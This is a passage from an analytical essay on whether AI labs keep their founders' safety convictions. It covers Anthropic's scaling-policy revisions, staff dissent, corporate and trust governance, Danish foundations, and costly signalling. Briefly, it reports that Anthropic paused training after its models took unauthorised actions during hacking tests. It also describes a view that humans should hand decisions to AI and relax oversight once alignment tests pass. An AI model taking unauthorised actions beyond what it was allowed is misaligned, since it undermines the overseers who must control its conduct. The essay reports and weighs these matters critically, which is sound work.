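| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic may also pause in other cases | Redefined the AI research threshold |
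| 3.2, April 2026 | Unchanged | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, a say over outside reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unchanged | Narrowed the AI research threshold; limited who sees full risk reports |

Some of these revisions made the policy stricter. The May 2025 change looks the most like normalisation of deviance, because Anthropic relaxed its level-3 security standard in the same month that it first had to apply that standard. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that criminals were more likely to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions than to steal it, and that few employees were capable of stealing it.

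The February 2026 change was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the equivalent safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

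Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite partly by what it had learned. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but the results were often ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

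Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once the dangers became clear, but American politics had moved away from such action. The company had suspected from the start that it could not build the strictest safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Without government help, keeping the promise could have meant stopping indefinitely while competitors carried on. Anthropic says it could have avoided this by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that doing so would have undermined the policy's spirit.

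Its main argument is that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful lab stops while careless ones continue, the careless labs set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor reported that an executive put the point more bluntly to TIME, asking what sense unilateral commitments made "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

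Barkett and colleagues' test for drift gives no clear answer here, because Anthropic cited both competitive pressure and new information about safety. Ambiguous safety tests are a good argument against automatic triggers, but a lab that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason to be careful, so they are a poor argument against pausing.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety promises worthless. They have a strong case. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would set the lab back, and by Anthropic's own account the safeguards it had needed so far were manageable. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation it is meant to deal with, in which one lab pauses and reckless ones pull ahead, "has not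 yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before it had been seriously tested.

In the company's favour, it announced the change and gave its reasons, much as the polio foundation did when it took up birth defects, so employees who had joined because of the promise could object or leave. Keeping the promise until it became inconvenient and then breaking it would have done more damage.

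The founders' presence did not prevent this change and may have made it easier. Kim and Kim found that start-ups changed less after a founder died, and argued that founders have unusual authority to change direction. A hired chief executive who dropped the pause might have seemed to be abandoning the mission. Amodei could present the decision as a better way to pursue the mission, and he could support it with an older founding belief, that a safety-minded lab needs to stay among the leaders. That belief was bound to conflict eventually with the promise to pause, and when it did, Anthropic kept the belief and dropped the promise.

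### When Anthropic would still slow down

The current policy commits Anthropic to delay its work in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the risk. It will then match their precautions and delay if it has to.

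Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic seems to expect. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The burden of proof has also reversed, as it did before the Challenger launch. Anthropic once had to show that its safeguards were adequate before it could continue, but now it has to stop only if it has good evidence about its competitors.

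OpenAI's Charter has a similar gap, although its promise depends on a rival, rather than OpenAI, being ahead. Neither company's promise clearly applies when several labs are level.

Despite its weaker promise, Anthropic had taken steps by September 2026 to pause training while it investigated unauthorised actions by its models during tests of their hacking skills, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Neither of the two situations seems to have applied, so Anthropic apparently did voluntarily what it had refused to promise seven months earlier. As at OpenAI, though, the pause followed an incident.

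### The threshold for accelerating AI research

One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic would cross it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Anthropic would also cross it if the company observed or expected progress at twice the normal rate, with automation the probable cause and further acceleration likely. Doubling is a demanding standard because progress compounds. If computing power and better methods together normally produced a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

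In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not apply if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. On 10 November it announced in its amended share filing that it had met the threshold anyway. It said it was relying on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

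The announcement has less effect than it would have had under the 2025 version of the policy, when a similar threshold would have obliged Anthropic to have stronger safeguards in place before it trained or released such models. The current policy calls for closer monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development, ambitious security research and an outside review of its risk reports. Crossing the threshold now also makes the two promises about competitors relevant, but OpenAI and Google are probably too close behind for Anthropic to claim a clear lead.

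Anthropic deserves some credit for acting on a forecast instead of waiting for proof. But the statement was less awkward for investors than it might appear, since the company plans to accelerate AI research. The Future of Life Institute and its president, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

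### What Anthropic's staff believe

Amodei works hard to teach employees his beliefs. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), says he leads them with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that they jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". This fits Schein's account of how founders teach their beliefs. Even so, by August 2026 Amodei was reportedly worried that new recruits were not joining for the mission (Landymore, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, 2026).

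Growth has also reduced what ordinary employees can check. Anthropic used to promise all staff with regular clearance a complete copy of its risk reports. Since July 2026 it has promised the complete version to at least 200 people and a lightly redacted one to the rest. It gave its "ongoing growth" as one reason for holding sensitive information more tightly.

The best evidence about what staff believe comes from Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. As he left, he publicly warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed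 no competitor would be as responsible.

Two current employees then supported parts of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, confirmed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity about AI developers in general. He said more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

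These statements are unusually good evidence because they were awkward for the company. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Mowshowitz found that its filing mentioned existential risk only briefly. Someone repeating the official line would not have volunteered that there was no plan. But both men lead safety research, so they are among the employees most likely to be worried. Such worry is also not unique to Anthropic. In a 2022 survey, which Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming mainly because it covers only ten years.

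If Marks is right about seniority, the belief is strongest among the people with the most influence, which is reassuring for now. But if the less concerned people are the newer ones who will hold the senior posts later, the same pattern could mean the belief is being diluted.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Another belief may be growing alongside the fear. On 25 November 2026 Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The article, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang both said people should stay in charge.

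Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and argued that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination or democratic legitimacy. He distinguished AI that governs people from AI that does a job for them, such as driving a car, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He also accused rival chief executives of relying on slogans, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. But The Straits Times pointed out that he did not address the earlier remarks Axios had quoted, and Axios stood by its story.

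His answer shows only what he says he believes. Axios did not establish how many of his employees hold the view, and competitors had an obvious interest in making it sound typical.

Someone can hold this view and still share the founders' fear, because they can think that an AI with the wrong goals might kill everyone and that one with the right goals would govern better than politicians do. But they have a different idea of what safety is for. In their 2023 statement, the founders treated control as protection against systems whose goals might conflict with people's interests. If employees come to see control as temporary, they could treat a model's passing its alignment tests as a reason to give up oversight, even though Anthropic itself finds those tests unreliable.

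### Whether open dissent is a good sign

Dissent at Anthropic shows that the belief in AI's danger persists, because people don't argue in public about a belief they have forgotten. Senior employees seem able to dissent publicly without losing their jobs, and the company's policy rules out contracts that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Silence would be harder to interpret, because staff might be content, afraid or indifferent.

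But the dissenters complain that the belief has too little influence on decisions. Coxon accused his colleagues of understanding the danger and racing anyway, and Marks gave much the same explanation for why companies keep building. If they are right, people at Anthropic still believe AI is dangerous, but this no longer restrains them because they give more weight to the belief that someone worse would otherwise get there first.

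The company's response to dissent is therefore more informative than the fact that employees can speak up. Anthropic's leaders have responded to the wider alarm by calling for a slower pace across the industry, and Mowshowitz notes that they have accepted outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow down alone. It also matters whether people like Hubinger and Marks stay. If they do, and they persuade the company to make some expensive concessions, their dissent is part of how it makes decisions. If they leave one at a time, as Kokotajlo described happening at OpenAI, Anthropic could keep all seven founders and still lose the people who hold the founders to what they said.

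## Can ownership and legal structure preserve a mission after founders leave?

Founders can legally pass their powers and duties to people they will never meet, but they can't make those people share their beliefs about AGI. Legal power also depends on other people's cooperation. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit used their clear authority to dismiss Altman, but they agreed to take him back five days later.

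### Five devices and who can enforce them

Founders who want a mission to outlast them have five main devices, which they can combine.

| Device | How it works | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Once the founders are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit control | A charity without owners controls the company | The state's attorney general; donors only rarely | The charity's directors, under the attorney general's supervision | Directors usually choose their successors |
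| Public benefit corporation | Directors must weigh a public purpose against profit | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Directors and shareholders together | New directors inherit the duty |
| Purpose trust | Trustees hold shares to serve a goal, not named people | Whoever the trust's terms name | Whoever the trust's terms name | Trustees usually choose their successors |
| Special voting shares | Some shares carry far more votes than others | The holder, by voting | Usually nobody without the holder's consent | They lapse or pass to someone else |
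| Published charter | The company states its principles | Nobody, unless it is part of a contract | The company's leaders | New leaders can keep, reinterpret or drop it |

A published charter here means a public statement such as OpenAI's 2018 Charter, not the legal charter that every company files.

The legal duties of a public benefit corporation protect its mission only weakly. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Delaware's version, under which directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects and its stated public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over this duty, and they need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, a stake worth $2 million if that is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. At that price, about 24,100 shares would have been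 enough, and many investment funds own that much. Even when shareholders can sue, Delaware judges rarely overrule directors who were well informed and had no personal interest in a decision.

Since 2020, Delaware has let a public benefit corporation give up that status by a simple majority of shareholders' votes, unless its charter requires more. The directors have to propose the change first, so it matters a great deal who chooses them.

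### The non-profit and the capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Nobody owned it, so nobody could take its profits or sell it, but it also had no shares to sell when it needed money for computing power. In March 2019 its leaders set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money. They capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

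OpenAI's cap on investors' returns would matter only if the company became extraordinarily profitable. The cap therefore made the founders' belief that AGI could create enormous wealth, and that this wealth should benefit everyone, part of a contract. OpenAI also advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, compares OpenAI with Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's in a paper with Idan Reiter. He told Gioino (*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026) that nobody at OpenAI had ever picked the company's structure as the best one possible. He said OpenAI's leaders had chosen to make it a non-profit, and when they needed investors, they did what that choice still allowed.

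### Why the board could not make its decision last

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) voted to dismiss Altman. They said he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned. They could do this without the consent of the staff, the investors or Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, but each could withhold something the company needed.

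Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that deal at risk. Investors had no vote on who ran the company, but they could refuse to invest more. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, had a licence to its technology and offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. That offer made the staff's threat credible, because they could continue much the same work there.

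Toner reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. She had a legal point, since the directors owed their duty to the mission and not to investors. But if OpenAI had collapsed, many of its researchers would probably have gone to Microsoft, which was not controlled by a non-profit. The directors could choose who ran OpenAI, but they couldn't stop its staff from building AGI elsewhere. They also explained their decision poorly, which probably lost them support among employees who shared their concerns.

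Fried argues that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman is still in charge and the directors who cared about safety are gone. That is mostly right, although D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat. It is harder to show that OpenAI became less safe as a result, since nobody knows what it would have done if the board had not acted.

The crisis may make such a board look weaker than it would be after the founders have left. Altman had hired many of the employees who defended him, and investors had backed him personally. A board would probably find it easier to dismiss a professional manager it had appointed two years earlier.

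### What OpenAI's non-profit can do now

Public officials probably did more than OpenAI's founders, donors or employees to preserve the non-profit's control of the company. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended that control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged it in court.

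OpenAI's restructuring, completed in October 2025, removed the cap on profits and turned the company into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. If OpenAI became so valuable that the old caps would have applied, the Foundation could receive a much smaller part of the gains than under the 2019 terms.

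The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. Delaware's attorney general also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. This is much stricter than the usual duty to balance the two.

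Whether a veto is used depends on who holds it. As Gioino points out, nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the people who might block a release are mostly the people who oversee the company's business plans. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, was an exception at the time of the restructuring and could attend the company's board meetings only as an observer.

Fried worries instead that the Foundation's directors are as free as the board was in 2023 to do something that badly harms investors. He doesn't expect this from the current directors, but argues that a structure has to work with successors who may be less agreeable. He also says that if the agreement makes it difficult to sell shares to the public, he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change it.

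None of these powers depends on Altman or Brockman staying. If both left, the Foundation would still appoint the company's directors, and it might find a new chief executive easier to control. But the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so the board's views could change without any change to the rules.

### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

Musk, a donor and founder who had left OpenAI, tried to enforce its founding purpose. He sued in California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had given about $38 million. In February 2025, he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's assets, but OpenAI's board refused. The next month, a judge declined to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued.

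At the trial in 2026, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, according to Gioino.

The verdict in Musk's lawsuit doesn't establish that OpenAI had been faithful to its mission. Musk had to prove not only that OpenAI's purpose had changed but also that his donations came with conditions a court could enforce, and OpenAI argued that he had sued too late. He was also poorly placed to defend the non-profit, because he ran a competing lab and, by OpenAI's account, had once wanted control of a for-profit OpenAI.

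The case shows how little a founder can count on the courts after leaving. Musk had been co-chair, had given millions and could afford any lawyer he liked. A former researcher with the same complaint would have had much less chance of getting to trial. (The trial did make many private emails public, which may be more useful to outsiders than the verdict.)

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

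Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's outside lawyers explained the original design of this purpose trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. A holding company for the seven co-founders has a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors.

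Ordinary investors buy Class A shares and divide the remaining 49.9% of the vote, so they can't outvote the founders if the founders vote together. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the Class F vote.

The trust can choose most of the people who oversee Anthropic, but it doesn't run the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

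The trust's majority has also been less secure in practice than it sounds. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates the majority to 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, who held another of the trust's seats, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust had still not replaced him by 7 October. His resignation left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Dario Amodei able to break most ties as chief executive. The trust therefore lacked a majority for most of the six months after it gained one.

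Outsiders have struggled to establish who can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that shareholders could apparently modify or abolish it. Fried considers this an advantage, arguing that trustees are less likely to do anything extreme if they know investors can remove them. But loops found nothing in the company's legal charter that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust's own agreement. Four days before Anthropic's filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the trust's terms.

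Mowshowitz interprets the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support. Employees receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a plan to use such shares as a tie-breaker on some issues. If Mowshowitz is right, people inside Anthropic now check the trustees, as Fried expected investors to do.

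Companies without votes can still have influence, as Microsoft did in 2023. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, in shares that carry no ordinary votes, but both also supply it with computing power. Zinner reports that Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year from September 2026. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from selling shares, which would cover those bills for well over a year. After that, directors who wanted a long pause would have to explain how Anthropic could keep paying its suppliers with less to sell. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used its contract to put pressure on Anthropic.

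### What changes as Anthropic's founders leave

The founders' share keeps its 50.1% of the vote as founders leave, so those who remain each have more power. A majority of them decides how to cast its votes. If they can't agree, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, which in effect lets those shareholders decide.

| Founders left in the holding company | How many must agree | What happens to the 50.1% |
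|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Four founders control it |
| 6 | 4 | A 3–3 split leaves the decision to Class A shareholders |
| 5 | 3 | Three founders control it |
| 4 | 3 | A 2–2 split leaves the decision to Class A shareholders |
| 3 | 2 | Two founders control it |
| 2 or fewer, for 90 days | None | The share lapses |

This gives a worried founder a reason to stay. If two of the seven thought Anthropic had become reckless and gave up their places in the holding company in protest, the other five would control the same 50.1% with nobody to argue against them. The rule is based on membership of the holding company, so it also matters whether a founder who quits Anthropic has to leave that company too.

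When only three founders remain, any two of them can outvote every other shareholder on general matters. If the three included Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings could do this together. A fifth departure would then end the founders' control after 90 days, unless a founder rejoined before then. The change would be sudden because the structure has no intermediate stage, such as one where the founders hold 30% or 10% of the vote.

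Once the share lapsed, Class A shareholders would elect three directors and the trust would still elect four. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust would then run Anthropic. The trust's power has no expiry date, and its trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote. They must first notify a committee of Anthropic's board, on which Daniela Amodei sits, but this requirement doesn't give the committee a veto.

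Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that once the founders' share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms. With seven directors, the groups would have two, two and three members, so if the trust's share were gone too, hostile shareholders would need at least two annual elections to win a majority. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public purpose even if someone uncommitted to it obtained the Class T share.

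### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben & Jerry's shows what can happen when the guardians of a company's mission have to fight its owner. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Any disagreements stayed private for two decades.

In 2021 the independent directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever objected, some American states sold their Unilever shares, and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream there and in the territories Israel controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. It later separated its whole ice cream business from the rest of the company. Greenfield resigned during a further dispute over the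 brand's politics.

Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will harm investors and defeat their own purpose. Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The dispute probably caused only part of that fall, since Unilever's failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer business also alarmed investors during that period.

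The agreement lasted for two decades, which is longer than any AI lab has existed. It failed when the directors made a decision that cost Unilever a lot of money. The directors had a contract, but Unilever owned the business and could sell parts of it. Anthropic's trust is stronger because it elects most of the board, whereas the directors had to argue with a parent company. But like them, the trust has no money in the business.

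### Danish foundations

Denmark has much longer experience with ownership by guardians. A founder permanently gives a controlling stake to a foundation, which has no owners and must follow a charter. A government authority supervises the foundation and must approve important changes to that charter. Foundations control several of the country's largest companies, including Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk.

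Steen Thomsen and colleagues at Copenhagen Business School found in 2018 that foundations that own companies keep their shares longer than other owners and replace managers less often. Their companies also borrow less and survive longer. The comparison may overstate the benefits of foundation ownership, because founders seldom create a foundation for a failing business. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone still shared the founder's convictions.

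Danish foundations do use their power. In October 2025 the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk pushed out the drug company's chairman and other independent directors after disagreeing with them about how quickly to change the board. Novo Nordisk's staff did not force the foundation to back down, whereas OpenAI's staff had forced its board to. Novo Nordisk's staff had no popular founder to defend, and they could hardly have taken the company's patents and factories to a rival.

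OpenAI's present structure is closer to the Danish model than Anthropic's is, because its Foundation both appoints the board and owns a large part of the company. A guardian with its own stake loses money when its decisions lower the company's value, which should make it less reckless than Fried fears. But the stake also gives it a reason to avoid delays. If OpenAI's shares fell by half, so would the value of the Foundation's largest asset, and it would have less to give to good causes.

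The missions differ too. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and selling more beer helps pay for that. An AI lab's founders may want their successors to stop selling its main product if that product becomes too dangerous. The Danish record offers little evidence that a foundation would do that.

### Powers without convictions

The people appointed to guard a mission can leave too, and Anthropic's trustees have turned over more than its founders. The first five trustees, announced in 2023, included Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who had worked for years on keeping advanced AI under control. By October 2026, only one of the five, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still a trustee, and one seat on the trust was empty. Lichtenberg lists Shah's colleagues as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke,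 a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

The trustees are distinguished people, and some may worry about AI as much as Christiano does. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees have the same powers either way, but how they use them depends on how dangerous they think AGI is, and the trust's terms can't determine that.

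The duty to balance profit against humanity's benefit has the same weakness. A board that put the chance of disaster from a new model at 10% would probably refuse to release it, while a board that put it at 0.1% might approve, and both could be obeying the law. Anthropic now publishes an annual assessment of its progress towards its stated purpose, starting with its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Each assessment ends with comments from the trust, which gives trustees a regular chance to object in public, but they would do so only if they saw something wrong.

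Founders can protect a mission somewhat better by letting an outside institution choose its guardians. Members of the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters still choose the Carlsberg Foundation's directors, which makes it likely that people who care about science will run it. An AI lab could give a similar role to a scientific body, though it would have to find one whose members were likely to stay worried about AGI.

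Specific duties are also more likely to survive than general ones. A court can check whether a foundation kept its majority of votes, and Delaware's attorney general can object if OpenAI's directors weigh shareholders' profits in a safety decision. But that rule has an effect only if the directors recognise that a decision is about safety, and people who no longer fear AGI will recognise fewer such decisions.

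## What can outsiders infer from a lab's public behaviour?

Outsiders can learn a little about a lab's beliefs from what its leaders say, and rather more from decisions that cost the lab money or slow its work. Appearing to fear AGI helps a lab recruit and reassure governments, so its leaders have a reason to keep up the appearance even if the fear has gone. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, describes the general problem that people can't credibly reveal private knowledge when others know they have a reason to misrepresent it.

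### Cheap and costly signals

A public statement is weak evidence of a belief if an organisation without that belief could make it just as easily. For example, OpenAI's public policy agenda, published in June (OpenAI, 2026), opens by restating the company's mission. Leaders who had stopped believing in the mission would have had no reason to leave it out.

A costly signal is an action that an organisation without the belief would find expensive to imitate. The net cost must be higher for people who don't hold the belief, so spending money is not enough on its own. Delaying a new model loses the same sales whatever its managers believe, but only managers who think the model might cause a catastrophe see some safety in return. Sponsoring a conference on AI safety also costs money, but it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of manager because both get the same good publicity.

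CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal in AI:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs** fall at the start, as when a company builds expensive facilities for testing models.
- **Instalment costs** fall later and keep coming, as with continuing outside verification.
- **Reducible costs** fall at the start, but the company can recover some of them, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

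A commitment binds a lab only as far as its wording does. Anthropic's promise to pause had exceptions, although many people thought it was binding until the company withdrew it in February 2026. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and that the second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anyone who had read these exceptions had good reason to treat the promise as a weaker signal from the start.

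A signal also becomes less informative as more companies send it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) asks how easily a developer could fake a signal, and how its meaning changes once developers are rewarded for sending it. When Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, no other company had one. Eleven have since followed, and California now requires large developers to publish one, so merely having a framework no longer sets a lab apart.

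### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. In terms of odds, it is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is held ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that a lab's leaders still think AGI is dangerous. The likelihoods below are illustrative guesses, not measurements.

| Evidence over a year | Chance if the belief is held | Chance if it is not | Probability that it is held |
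|---|---|---|---|
| The lab restates its pledge | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| A safety leader resigns publicly | 0.3 | 0.6 | 33% |
| The lab cancels a launch on safety grounds | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% |
| The lab cancels no launch on safety grounds | 0.7 | 0.95 | 42% |

The restated pledge raises the probability that the lab is sincere from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, because almost any lab would restate it. The resignation lowers it from 50% to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.6), or about 33%. Cancelling out one resignation would take 13 restated pledges, even if each counted as separate evidence. A cancelled launch changes the probability most because, although it is unlikely even at a sincere lab, it is much less likely at an insincere one.

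People who disagree about a lab often disagree about these likelihoods. Someone might argue that careful labs hire more worried researchers and so have more of them resign publicly. If that raised the first figure for a resignation from 0.3 to 0.5, the probability would fall only to 45%.

Three resignations provide less than three times as much evidence as one, because colleagues react to the same events, talk to one another, and sometimes lose a reason to stay when their friends leave. Sutskever and Leike, for example, led the same team at OpenAI and left in the same month. Applying the rule separately to each of three resignations would reduce the probability that the belief is held to 11%, but this would be right only if each person had decided to leave independently. Suppose instead that after the first resignation, the chance of each further one is 0.7 if the belief is held and 0.8 if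 it is not. Three resignations would then reduce the probability to 28%.

### Revised policies

Safety frameworks are public, so outsiders can compare each version with the last. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. When a revision changed what an existing commitment required, it weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere 75% of the time.

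Zhu also found that for 64% of changes, readers could not have identified what had changed and in which direction from the company's own account of the revision. The figure was higher for weakened commitments (70%) than for strengthened ones (52%). Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as AI that substantially accelerated research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It later removed the number and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

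Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause looks a little less open when compared with the rest of the revision. The company explained the withdrawal at length, but in that explanation it did not identify 58 of the revision's 86 changes. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. This was Anthropic's largest revision, and the company did not publish a marked-up copy of it, as it does for most revisions.

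Revisions can mislead because a weaker text doesn't always mean a weaker practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that some changes may affect only what a company discloses, and that outsiders struggle to distinguish adaptation from weakening when nobody has published the reasons. xAI replaced some firm wording with discretionary wording in 2025 and has published no account of its revisions. Zhu doesn't infer intent, because the people who write such accounts may just be more enthusiastic about what they have added. Claude models did much of the coding of changes under Zhu's direction, and no second person coded them independently, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

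### Delayed launches

Delaying a release can show that a lab's leaders will give up revenue or a competitive lead because of a danger. In April 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but declined to release the model generally because it was so good at hacking. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, explains that Anthropic gave selected partners access so that defenders could prepare before other developers had similar models. Less than two months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, so it was more cautious in this case than its policy might have suggested.

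Outsiders rarely know the whole reason for a delay. A model may be unfinished or too expensive to run, and calling it too powerful to release is also good advertising. The Mythos decision is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders feared criminals and spies using the model, but much weaker evidence that they feared losing control of it themselves.

Outsiders can also learn from how long a delay lasts. When OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that work on Astra had stopped for two weeks and that a larger training run was still on hold, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. An open-ended hold on the model meant to keep OpenAI competitive is harder to explain without real concern than a two-week pause, which almost any company could absorb.

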